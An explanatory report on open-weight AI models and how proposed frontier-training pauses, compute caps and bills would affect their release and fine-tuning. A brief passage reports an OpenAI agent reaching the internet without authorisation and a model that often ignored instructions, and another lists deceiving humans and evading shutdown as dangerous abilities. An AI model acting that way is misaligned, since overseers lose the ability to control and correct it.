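# Open-weight AI models and centralised control under a pause in frontier development

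## What are open weights, centralised control and a development pause?

Chatbots, coding assistants and other current AI systems run on large models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. A computer calculates the weights during training. Some developers publish the finished weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Proposals to stop or slow the training of the most capable models would affect the two groups differently.

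An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted, or closed, model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. The strongest models are hosted, but their lead is small. The open-weight lag is the time between a hosted model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, puts this lag at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

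### Training, post-training and running

Training starts with text and other material, cut into tokens (words and pieces of words). The training program has the model predict each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Post-training is any further training of the resulting model. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever led to success. Developers use post-training to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but also to make it more capable. In October 2026, the French developer Mistral reported that its Large 4 model had gained 13 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, after three more weeks of reinforcement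 learning, bringing its score to 41%. The Beijing company Moonshot AI made its new flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to the earlier Kimi K3 and replacing some of its internal layers, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Developers can also use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

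Running a model uses its weights to compute an answer without changing them, and takes far less hardware than training it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral's examples for running the model need eight GPUs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

### What a download allows

The provider of a hosted model can read customers' requests, refuse them, change the model overnight or close accounts. A person who downloads a model's weights can run it on machines of their choice, where the developer can't monitor its use or switch it off. That person can also fine-tune the model for a specialised job, examine its inner workings, share copies, or remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of removing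 safeguards as minimal, and adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else. A developer that regrets a release can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, even if it takes down its own download page.

People who download an open-weight model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. A version compressed to half a byte per weight still takes 1.4 terabytes, which IT之家 points out is more than a single consumer graphics card can realistically handle. Smaller models need less hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-weight model running on two top-end Apple desktop computers. People without such hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting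 company, and Meta named seven platforms offering Muse Spark Open on its release day. A host can monitor and refuse requests as any provider can, but a customer refused by one host may find another or buy the hardware.

Licences restrict some of this on paper. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and take in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such a term is somewhat enforceable because a large hosting company is identifiable and has assets. Terms against harmful use are harder to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes.

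Open-weight is also a weaker claim than open-source. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's code. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and the data, or at least a full account of the data. Of 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined, none included the account of the training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. A Swiss public consortium, however, released the weights, data and training code of its national model. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the usual practice "open distribution" because outsiders still cannot see how the developer built the model or why it behaves as it does. His concern is with science and accountability. The missing data matters less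 for a pause, because anyone with the hardware can run the model and train it further, even though nobody can rebuild it from scratch without the data.

### Why limits count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights that take part in processing each token, and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. N can be much smaller than the size of the file. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some parts of the model at a time, and about 52 billion weights are at work on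 any one token.

By the formula, training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 3,800 chips each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training would last about 46 days. Running the finished model takes around two operations per active weight, or 10¹¹ per token, so it would have to process some 60 trillion tokens to use as much computing as its training did.

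Rule-makers like this number because a developer can calculate it from the plan before training begins, and an inspector can check it against chips, electricity and time. It also doesn't change with the price of chips, as a limit in dollars would. Rule-makers are worried about dangerous capability, but tests can reveal that only once a model exists. They use compute as a proxy because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The proxy is imprecise, since better methods and data can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach and presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its relief for freely licensed models does not extend to those with systemic risk, as news.at notes. The invented model would fall below the threshold.

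### Four measures that go by one name

In the strict sense, a development pause is a temporary or conditional stop to training models beyond a stated limit, such as a number of FLOP. A halt is a pause with no fixed end. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, for example by capping how much the largest permitted training run can grow each year. All three apply to models that do not exist yet.

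Release restrictions apply to models that have already been built. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. They also describe a Chinese government draft from October 2026 that would ban the export of certain AI tools for cyberattack and could limit the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models.

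Restricting use means limiting who may work with a model, or for what purpose, while the model continues to exist. Licence terms and government orders can both do this. According to Stanford HAI, the US Commerce Department used an export-control order in 2026 to make Anthropic take two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. The order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers that held both models. If the weights had been on private disks around the world, the department would have had no single company to send the order to.

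Pausing frontier training and restricting open weights are separate measures, and a law can impose either without the other. Suppose a laboratory finishes a frontier model in September, and a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP takes effect on 1 October. The laboratory can still legally publish the model's weights in November, allowing anyone to download them. If the law instead bans publishing such weights but does not restrict training, the laboratory can keep its September model private and start a training run ten times as large, advancing the frontier out of public view.

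Something similar happened with OpenAI's hosted models. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had partly suspended training of its most advanced systems after one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got onto the internet without authorisation. Four days later it launched a mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In between, it dropped the stronger GPT-6.1 Astra because it frequently ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Someone who read only that OpenAI had "paused" would have learned little about what customers could buy that week.

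Under centralised control, a few companies or public bodies decide who may train, hold or use the most capable models. A company can pause its own work without this, but it is harder to see how a pause could bind everyone without some centralised control.

### Who publishes weights, and why

Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models at the end of 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews. DeepSeek has V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi has MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and Mistral compares its own model with both. Alibaba's Qwen series is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, but in November Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, and promised smaller versions instead, according to The Straits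 Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and the larger Muse Spark Open in October (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). It keeps the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025 but, as Fortune (2025) observed, kept the training data and methods behind its best systems secret. Publicly backed institutes, such as the Swiss consortium, are a smaller group of open-weight developers.

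Moonshot and Mistral publish their best models, while Meta and OpenAI publish their second best, as Alibaba has just started to do. Staged release means widening access in steps, from a monitored service towards downloadable weights, as evidence allows. The Moonshot and Mistral releases resembled this, because each company sold API access for two or three weeks before releasing the weights. But both had promised the weights in advance, so the schedule seems to have mattered at least as much as the evidence.

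Direct income is a poor explanation for why companies give away models that are so expensive to build. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by its chief technology officer in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). For Moonshot, the likelier reason is a shortage of computing power. It had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, and *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) argues that publishing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' hardware. Mistral sells to customers who want the independence of owning and controlling their AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that advanced AI should not be concentrated among a few companies, and Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, wants the most advanced capabilities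 opened as widely as possible, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

National influence is also part of the case for open weights in the United States and China. OpenAI has called AI models "a form of soft power" and presented gpt-oss as a way to spread American standards. China's state news agency, Xinhua, presents open weights as a gift to less developed countries. Its *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) adds that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

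The publishers chose to give most of these reasons in public. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a private one in an October 2022 email to his board, which Willison (2026) quotes from court records. Altman wanted to release a model that people could run on home computers, and he expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A company may therefore release a model openly to hold back competitors as well as to serve users. This is one four-year-old email from one company, but Altman did not write it for the public.

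### The problem for a pause

A pause depends on knowing who has to stop. As long as frontier training takes thousands of chips and a handful of companies hold the resulting models, a government can list those companies, inspect them and bargain with them. Each release of a strong model's weights increases the number of people who can run the model, train it further, or serve customers whom a hosted provider has refused. Krikorian counts two million open models on Hugging Face and concludes that there is "no single kill switch to throw". The count supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because many of those models are small enough to run on a laptop and their owners could not train a frontier model.

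A better test of any one release is its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Withholding a model achieves little where people have another good way to get the same capability, such as a rival's model, theft or distillation. Both the marginal risk of a release and the benefit of withholding it depend on what others have already published. A pause needs decision-makers to be few and visible, and open release increases their number. Can a pause hold while developers keep releasing the weights of strong models? If not, is the centralised control needed to stop those releases justified?

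## What do the proposed pauses say about open weights?

Most proposals to pause or slow frontier AI don't mention published weights. They suit models that a company trains and keeps on its own servers, because an order to the company is enough to stop work on them. Once a model's weights are public, people who had no part in training it can continue that work. How a proposal would affect open-weight developers therefore depends on which acts it would stop: training, release, later modification or simply holding a copy.

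### Early calls to stop

The best-known call for a pause was a March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists backed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They asked laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", according to the letter as quoted in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill to stop the building of new AI data centres. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

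This request, which the laboratories did not follow, concerned only training. A laboratory with a finished model could have published its weights during the six months, and anyone with a weaker published model could have kept fine-tuning it. That hardly mattered in 2023, when no open-weight model came close to GPT-4. Today's leading open-weight models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the same threshold would now forbid anyone who downloaded one from training it further. The signatories did not say how to measure "more powerful" or what would end the pause.

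In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others signed a much shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Developers could still train and publish frontier models short of superintelligence. But someone might build superintelligence by further training a model they had downloaded. The prohibition would cover that person. The statement doesn't specify whether it would also cover the original publisher for supplying the starting model.

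OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever addressed open models in *Governance of superintelligence*, their May 2023 proposal for an international authority resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Below the threshold, they wanted companies and open-source projects to work without licences or audits. Above it, the power to restrict deployment could presumably include forbidding the release of weights. The effect on open weights would depend mostly on the threshold, for which they gave no figure.

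### Pacing in 2026

The industry's own proposals of 2026 were more cautious. In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause frontier development, which would not itself set a start date or stop anyone. To have that option, governments and companies would need ways to detect large training runs, order them to stop and check that they had. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason to prepare early: models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly.

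Publishing weights reduces the value of such an option. If a government decides in 2028 that models have become too dangerous, it can stop new training runs and order hosted models offline, as the US Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But it can't withdraw weights that developers published in 2026 and 2027. Anyone who wants to keep the option useful therefore has a reason to hold back the weights of models that are close to that level of danger.

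Anthropic has not asked for a ban, however. Amodei said in late July that he had "never advocated" one, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He was answering accusations that his company wanted to protect its hosted models from competition. In its position on open weights, Anthropic favoured restricting both industrial-scale distillation of American models and access to American chips. It expects that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without those chips. Both restrictions would slow some open-weight developers without any rule about publishing weights.

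After Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American frontier models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

A second document, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July and signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. Willison lists Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories were worried about competitive pressure between companies and wanted the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional ways to slow "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Their core request is for ways to slow this work, so it includes no limit, start date or end date.

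The request does not mention open weights either, and the term "automated AI development" does not distinguish between hosted and downloaded models. A strong open-weight model can write training code and run experiments too. Tools that tracked only the large laboratories would miss people doing this on their own hardware, but tracking everyone would require monitoring a great deal of ordinary computing.

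OpenAI was involved in both documents. Altman told reporters in Congress that the employees' petition was "very important", that OpenAI had taken part in its wording, and that open source was an "important part of the ecosystem", according to notes quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. He avoided the word "deceleration" but supported pacing, and was open to mandatory testing before deployment. His support for open source is compatible with pacing if pacing limits only new training, but it would conflict with mandatory testing if a test found a model too dangerous to publish, because a government would have to restrict open weights to act on the result.

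Amodei went further in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed embedding outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own and that Altman had promised to match it. None of the three steps is a rule about publishing weights. Embedded evaluators could examine a model before its developer released the weights, when their advice would be most useful, but they could not see what people did with it afterwards. Coordination on pace would have to include the Chinese companies that lead in open weights, or it would slow only their competitors.

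Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had set similar conditions earlier in the year. Hassabis would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, would turn such conditions into binding limits on training.

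### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version. An advanced system is generally one whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations closes a loophole, since developers can do some training arithmetic in whole numbers. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold each year.

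During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the president would appoint the department's head, so a president who was slow to fill its posts could prolong the pause, deliberately or not.

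The ban on fine-tuning matters most for open weights. Suppose that before the pause a hospital downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The hospital could apparently keep running the model, since that doesn't change its weights. But if its staff fine-tuned the model on their own medical notes, they would break the law, even if the work took one machine an afternoon, because the threshold depends on the computing used to train the original model. Customers of a hosted model would also lose fine-tuning, but the provider could switch the service off for all of them. With open weights, each person who held a copy would have to stop fine-tuning it themselves.

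After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The 10²⁵ threshold confirms this, and it exempts smaller open-weight models from the pause.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would regulate frontier development without pausing it. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of both development and deployment. Large frontier developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The framework would set out how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, protects its model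 weights, responds to incidents, and decides on deployment and internal use. A federal under secretary would have 180 days to make rules on the minimum contents of these frameworks, on licensing the outside bodies that check them, and on which changes to a model count as substantial.

The bill's coverage would depend on computing, revenue and spending. Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, described its target as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Unlike under the Sanders-Casar pause, a hospital or hobbyist who fine-tuned a downloaded model would almost certainly not be covered. A large company that published weights would need, under its framework, to protect them from theft until release and explain its decision to release them. It could keep the weights secure for months and then publish them, if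 its risk assessment supported release.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Who would have to comply | Start and end | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter (2023) | Training beyond GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At once, for at least six months | No mention |
| OpenAI leaders' international body (2023) | Growth in capability, and deployment above a threshold | Projects above the threshold | No dates | Open-source projects free below the threshold |
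| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Until scientific consensus and public support | No mention |
| Anthropic's option to pause (June 2026) | Nothing yet | Frontier developers, if someone used the option | No dates | Amodei does not support a ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Nothing yet; a request for tools | Nobody yet | No dates | No mention in the core request |
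| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | Pace of frontier work, by coordination | Leading laboratories first | No dates | No rule in the three steps |
| Sanders-Casar Act (September 2026) | Training and modification above 10²⁵ operations; superintelligence permanently | Any person or company | At once, until the department has staff and rules | Fine-tuning ban reaches downloaded models |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Nothing; frameworks and outside checks | Large frontier developers | No pause | Release falls under the developer's framework |

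### When is a model "easily" modified?

The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar Act could affect open weights more than the pause, depending on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their press release introducing the bill three weeks later, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, had a narrower definition. It dropped the words about modification and covered only a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* and The Standard's account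 of the bill both follow the narrower version.

A court would apply the bill's definitions, not a summary of them. The difference between the two still matters because anyone drafting a ban on dangerous models must decide how to treat models that are one step away from being dangerous.

Without that step, a developer could build a prohibited system, train it to refuse difficult tasks and present it as harmless. The abilities would still be in the weights, and anyone with access to them could remove the refusals at little cost. To find out what the system could do, an inspector would have to test it with the refusals removed. On this reading, the definition treats hosted and open-weight models alike, since the same weights have the same abilities wherever they are.

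The word "easily" makes that equal treatment hard to maintain. Only the provider of a hosted model, and any customers it allows to fine-tune, can modify the model, while anyone with enough hardware can modify an open-weight one. If "easily" means easily for the public, publishing a lawful model could make it unlawful even though its weights are unchanged.

The word also needs a limit on effort. Removing refusals takes little effort. Mistral's three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on Large 4 took far more expertise and probably a great many chips. Moonshot replaced some of Kimi K3's internal layers to make its successor. A judge could reasonably call the first change easy and the last one hard, but would have little guidance on cases in between. A law could settle this by setting a compute threshold and counting any ability that a competent team could bring out within it. The FRONTIER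 Act's rulemaking on substantial modifications would have to answer a similar question, but its answer would determine when a developer has new duties, not whether someone could go to prison for owning the model.

How easily a model can be turned into a prohibited system also changes with time. Suppose a company publishes a model in 2027, when the conversion would take a large laboratory a year. By 2029, better training methods have reduced this to a week on rented chips. The model now fits the early definition, though the company has done nothing since. The provider of a hosted model could have retired it in time, but a publisher can't recall released weights. A cautious publisher would therefore release only models well short of the limit, to allow for two or three years of progress in other people's methods. The early wording would in effect set a lower limit for publishing than for training.

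How close current models are to that limit depends on the rest of the definition. The earlier wording requires a system to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which is a low bar for systems that already write most of the code at the leading laboratories. A prosecutor could at least argue that a frontier model meets it, and Mozilla's estimate of how far open-weight models lag suggests that a published model might do so within months. That argument would be much harder to make under the later wording, which requires a system to exceed people in most domains.

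Open-weight developers have a more immediate reason to worry about the Act's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A model could have one of these abilities long before it exceeded people in most fields. Mythos Preview is probably an example because of its hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Chinese companies have been scaling back such abilities in their own models.

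The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. If a model is hosted, the department could have the provider retrain it, test the new version and delete the old one. The publisher of an open-weight model could also release a corrected version, but people who wanted the dangerous capability would keep the copy they had.

### Does publishing weights count as deployment?

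During the pause, the Act would forbid the deployment of unreleased advanced systems. For a hosted model, deployment fairly clearly means that the provider starts letting customers use it, but a company that publishes weights may never run the model for anyone. The ban would cover publishing weights if deployment means making a model available, but not if it means operating one. Under the second reading, a laboratory with a finished model could release its weights on the first day of the pause.

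The second reading fits the bill's purpose much better. A law would defeat its own purpose if it stopped a company from serving a model through a monitored interface but let it release the same model to everyone. Drafters can also settle the matter in one sentence. For example, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, defines deployment to include making a model available to others for use, modification or copying.

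Even with that definition, the word "unreleased" leaves a gap. Moonshot and Mistral both sold API access to their newest models before publishing the weights. If a pause began between those two steps, the model would already be released, so the ban on deploying unreleased systems might not prevent the company from publishing its weights. The same applies to every hosted frontier model already on sale. Their providers have strong commercial reasons to keep the weights private, but the pause as The Standard describes it would not require them to. Drafters could close the gap by treating the publication of weights as a separate deployment that needs its own permission.

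The approval stage after the pause has a similar problem. Approval for "public deployment" might depend on the provider's monitoring of requests. If the same approval also covered releasing the weights, a company could get permission because of its monitoring and then publish the weights, after which it could not monitor requests to copies run by others.

### Who would answer for a later modification?

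Suppose a company publishes a model in May, and in August an unrelated group trains it further until it meets the definition of superintelligence. A university still has the unchanged May version on a disk. The group has plainly developed a prohibited system under either wording of the ban.

The company's position depends on whether the definition includes the missing phrase, which covers systems that people can easily modify. If it does, and the strangers' work was easy, the May model was superintelligence from the start, and the company both developed and released it. If it doesn't, the company published a lawful model and other people did something unlawful with it. Prosecutors would then need other grounds, which the Act may supply. The Standard reports that the Act would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and that individuals who "recklessly" breach certain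 provisions would face criminal penalties. In criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A company would have a good defence if it had tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning and found none, but a poor one if it had found them and published the model anyway.

The university has only kept a file, but HK01 reports that the Act would prohibit owning or funding superintelligence, as well as developing and deploying it. Under the early wording, the university's copy, like every other, would become a banned system as soon as modification became easy. Its staff might not find out until they read about the strangers' work in the news. A fair rule would give holders notice and time to delete their copies, and punish only those who knowingly kept them.

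Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. A company could lose its right to operate, be dissolved and forfeit its assets, and employees who made no decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. With penalties this severe, an uncertain rule may deter releases as much as a clear ban would. Few company lawyers would approve a release whose legality depended on what strangers might achieve with the model two years later. If legislators want to stop the release of strong open-weight models, they can write that into the law and defend it. The early wording would have stopped many of these releases without anyone having to argue for a ban.

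### Where the bills stand

Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that the Sanders-Casar Act was still in committee in November 2026. The House version, H.R. 10538, is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version, S. 5493, is before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action. All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

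Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House version, wants a pause on advanced AI to top the agenda on the first day of the new Congress. President Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. According to The Standard, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, and the Act would require something close to such licensing once the pause ended. Not everyone who wants stricter rules fully supports the Act, either. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach".

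## How would a training cap affect those who publish weights?

The Sanders-Casar Act would leave many of its technical rules to a department that does not exist yet. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts a figure on almost every limit, so anyone can calculate what a given developer could still do. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

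### Three thresholds and sixteen chips

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders-Casar Act. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval before starting. It would have to open its training code and data to the coalition's technical body and estimate the number of operations in the run. US and Chinese inspectors would visit the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse the run or demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order the developer to stop if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical or self-driving systems, even above 10²⁴.

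A cap on training operations does little to limit capabilities if training methods keep getting more efficient. The technical body would therefore keep a list of permitted methods, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only those. A developer that found a better way to arrange a model's layers could not use it in a run that large until the technical body listed it.

To make the cap enforceable, the draft also restricts where chips can be kept. Any group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and owners could keep using their chips remotely. Smaller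 groups could stay where they were, unmonitored, as long as nobody linked them to get round the limit.

An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations a second, so 16 of them can perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶, reaching 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Training usually runs below the maximum rate, and 40% of it is a reasonable guess. An H100 works twice as fast with eight-bit numbers, so the full-rate column below also applies to an eight-bit run at 50% of the maximum, the case Scher and colleagues calculate. The draft counts each eight-bit operation as one full operation, so switching to eight-bit numbers would let a developer finish sooner but not fit more training under the cap.

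| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Tokens for a model with 37 billion active weights | 16 H100s at full rate | 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed above this | 45 billion | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training above this | 450 billion | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above this | 4.5 trillion | 2 years | 5 years |

The token column uses the size of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. It has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

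6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek used more than three times as much computation to train its model as the cap allows. To stay within the cap, it could have stopped after about 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of what it used, or made the model smaller. With 10 billion active weights, the cap allows almost 17 trillion tokens. A cap at this level would push publishers towards small models trained for a long time, which are also the easiest to run at home.

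Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the training compute of strong models from August 2025, to leave a margin for better methods. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate they use, so the cap would rule out repeating the training of open-weight models that are already more than a year old. New models under the cap could still be more capable than old ones, because a developer with the methods of late 2026 would get more out of 10²⁴ FLOP than DeepSeek could in 2024.

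### Models that are already public

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect that many of these will be public by the time a treaty takes effect, and they accept that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". The draft treaty would let monitored data centres keep running existing models, whether hosted or open-weight.

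The articles on training and chip use would not stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model it already had. Inspectors would have more influence over new models above 10²², since they might approve a run only if the developer keeps the weights private. The technical body could also test a new model after training to decide whether the thresholds need to change, but the article on testing does not make release depend on the results.

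The chip limit could still affect who runs the largest public models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, so a cluster with enough GPU memory to hold it would have to be in a declared facility. Muse Spark Open would take about 410 gigabytes at the same compression and would fit easily. Under the draft, people could run smaller models in private but would usually have to run the largest where inspectors could watch. This effect may be unintended, because Scher and colleagues included memory in the limit to stop people from spreading illegal training over many sites.

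The rule for further training is stricter. The draft would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and it treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit is about 450 billion tokens, which would take 3% of the computing used to train the original. Reinforcement learning also uses about two operations per active weight to generate each token of the model's attempts. The draft's definition of a training run probably covers these operations, which would lower the limit to about 340 billion tokens.

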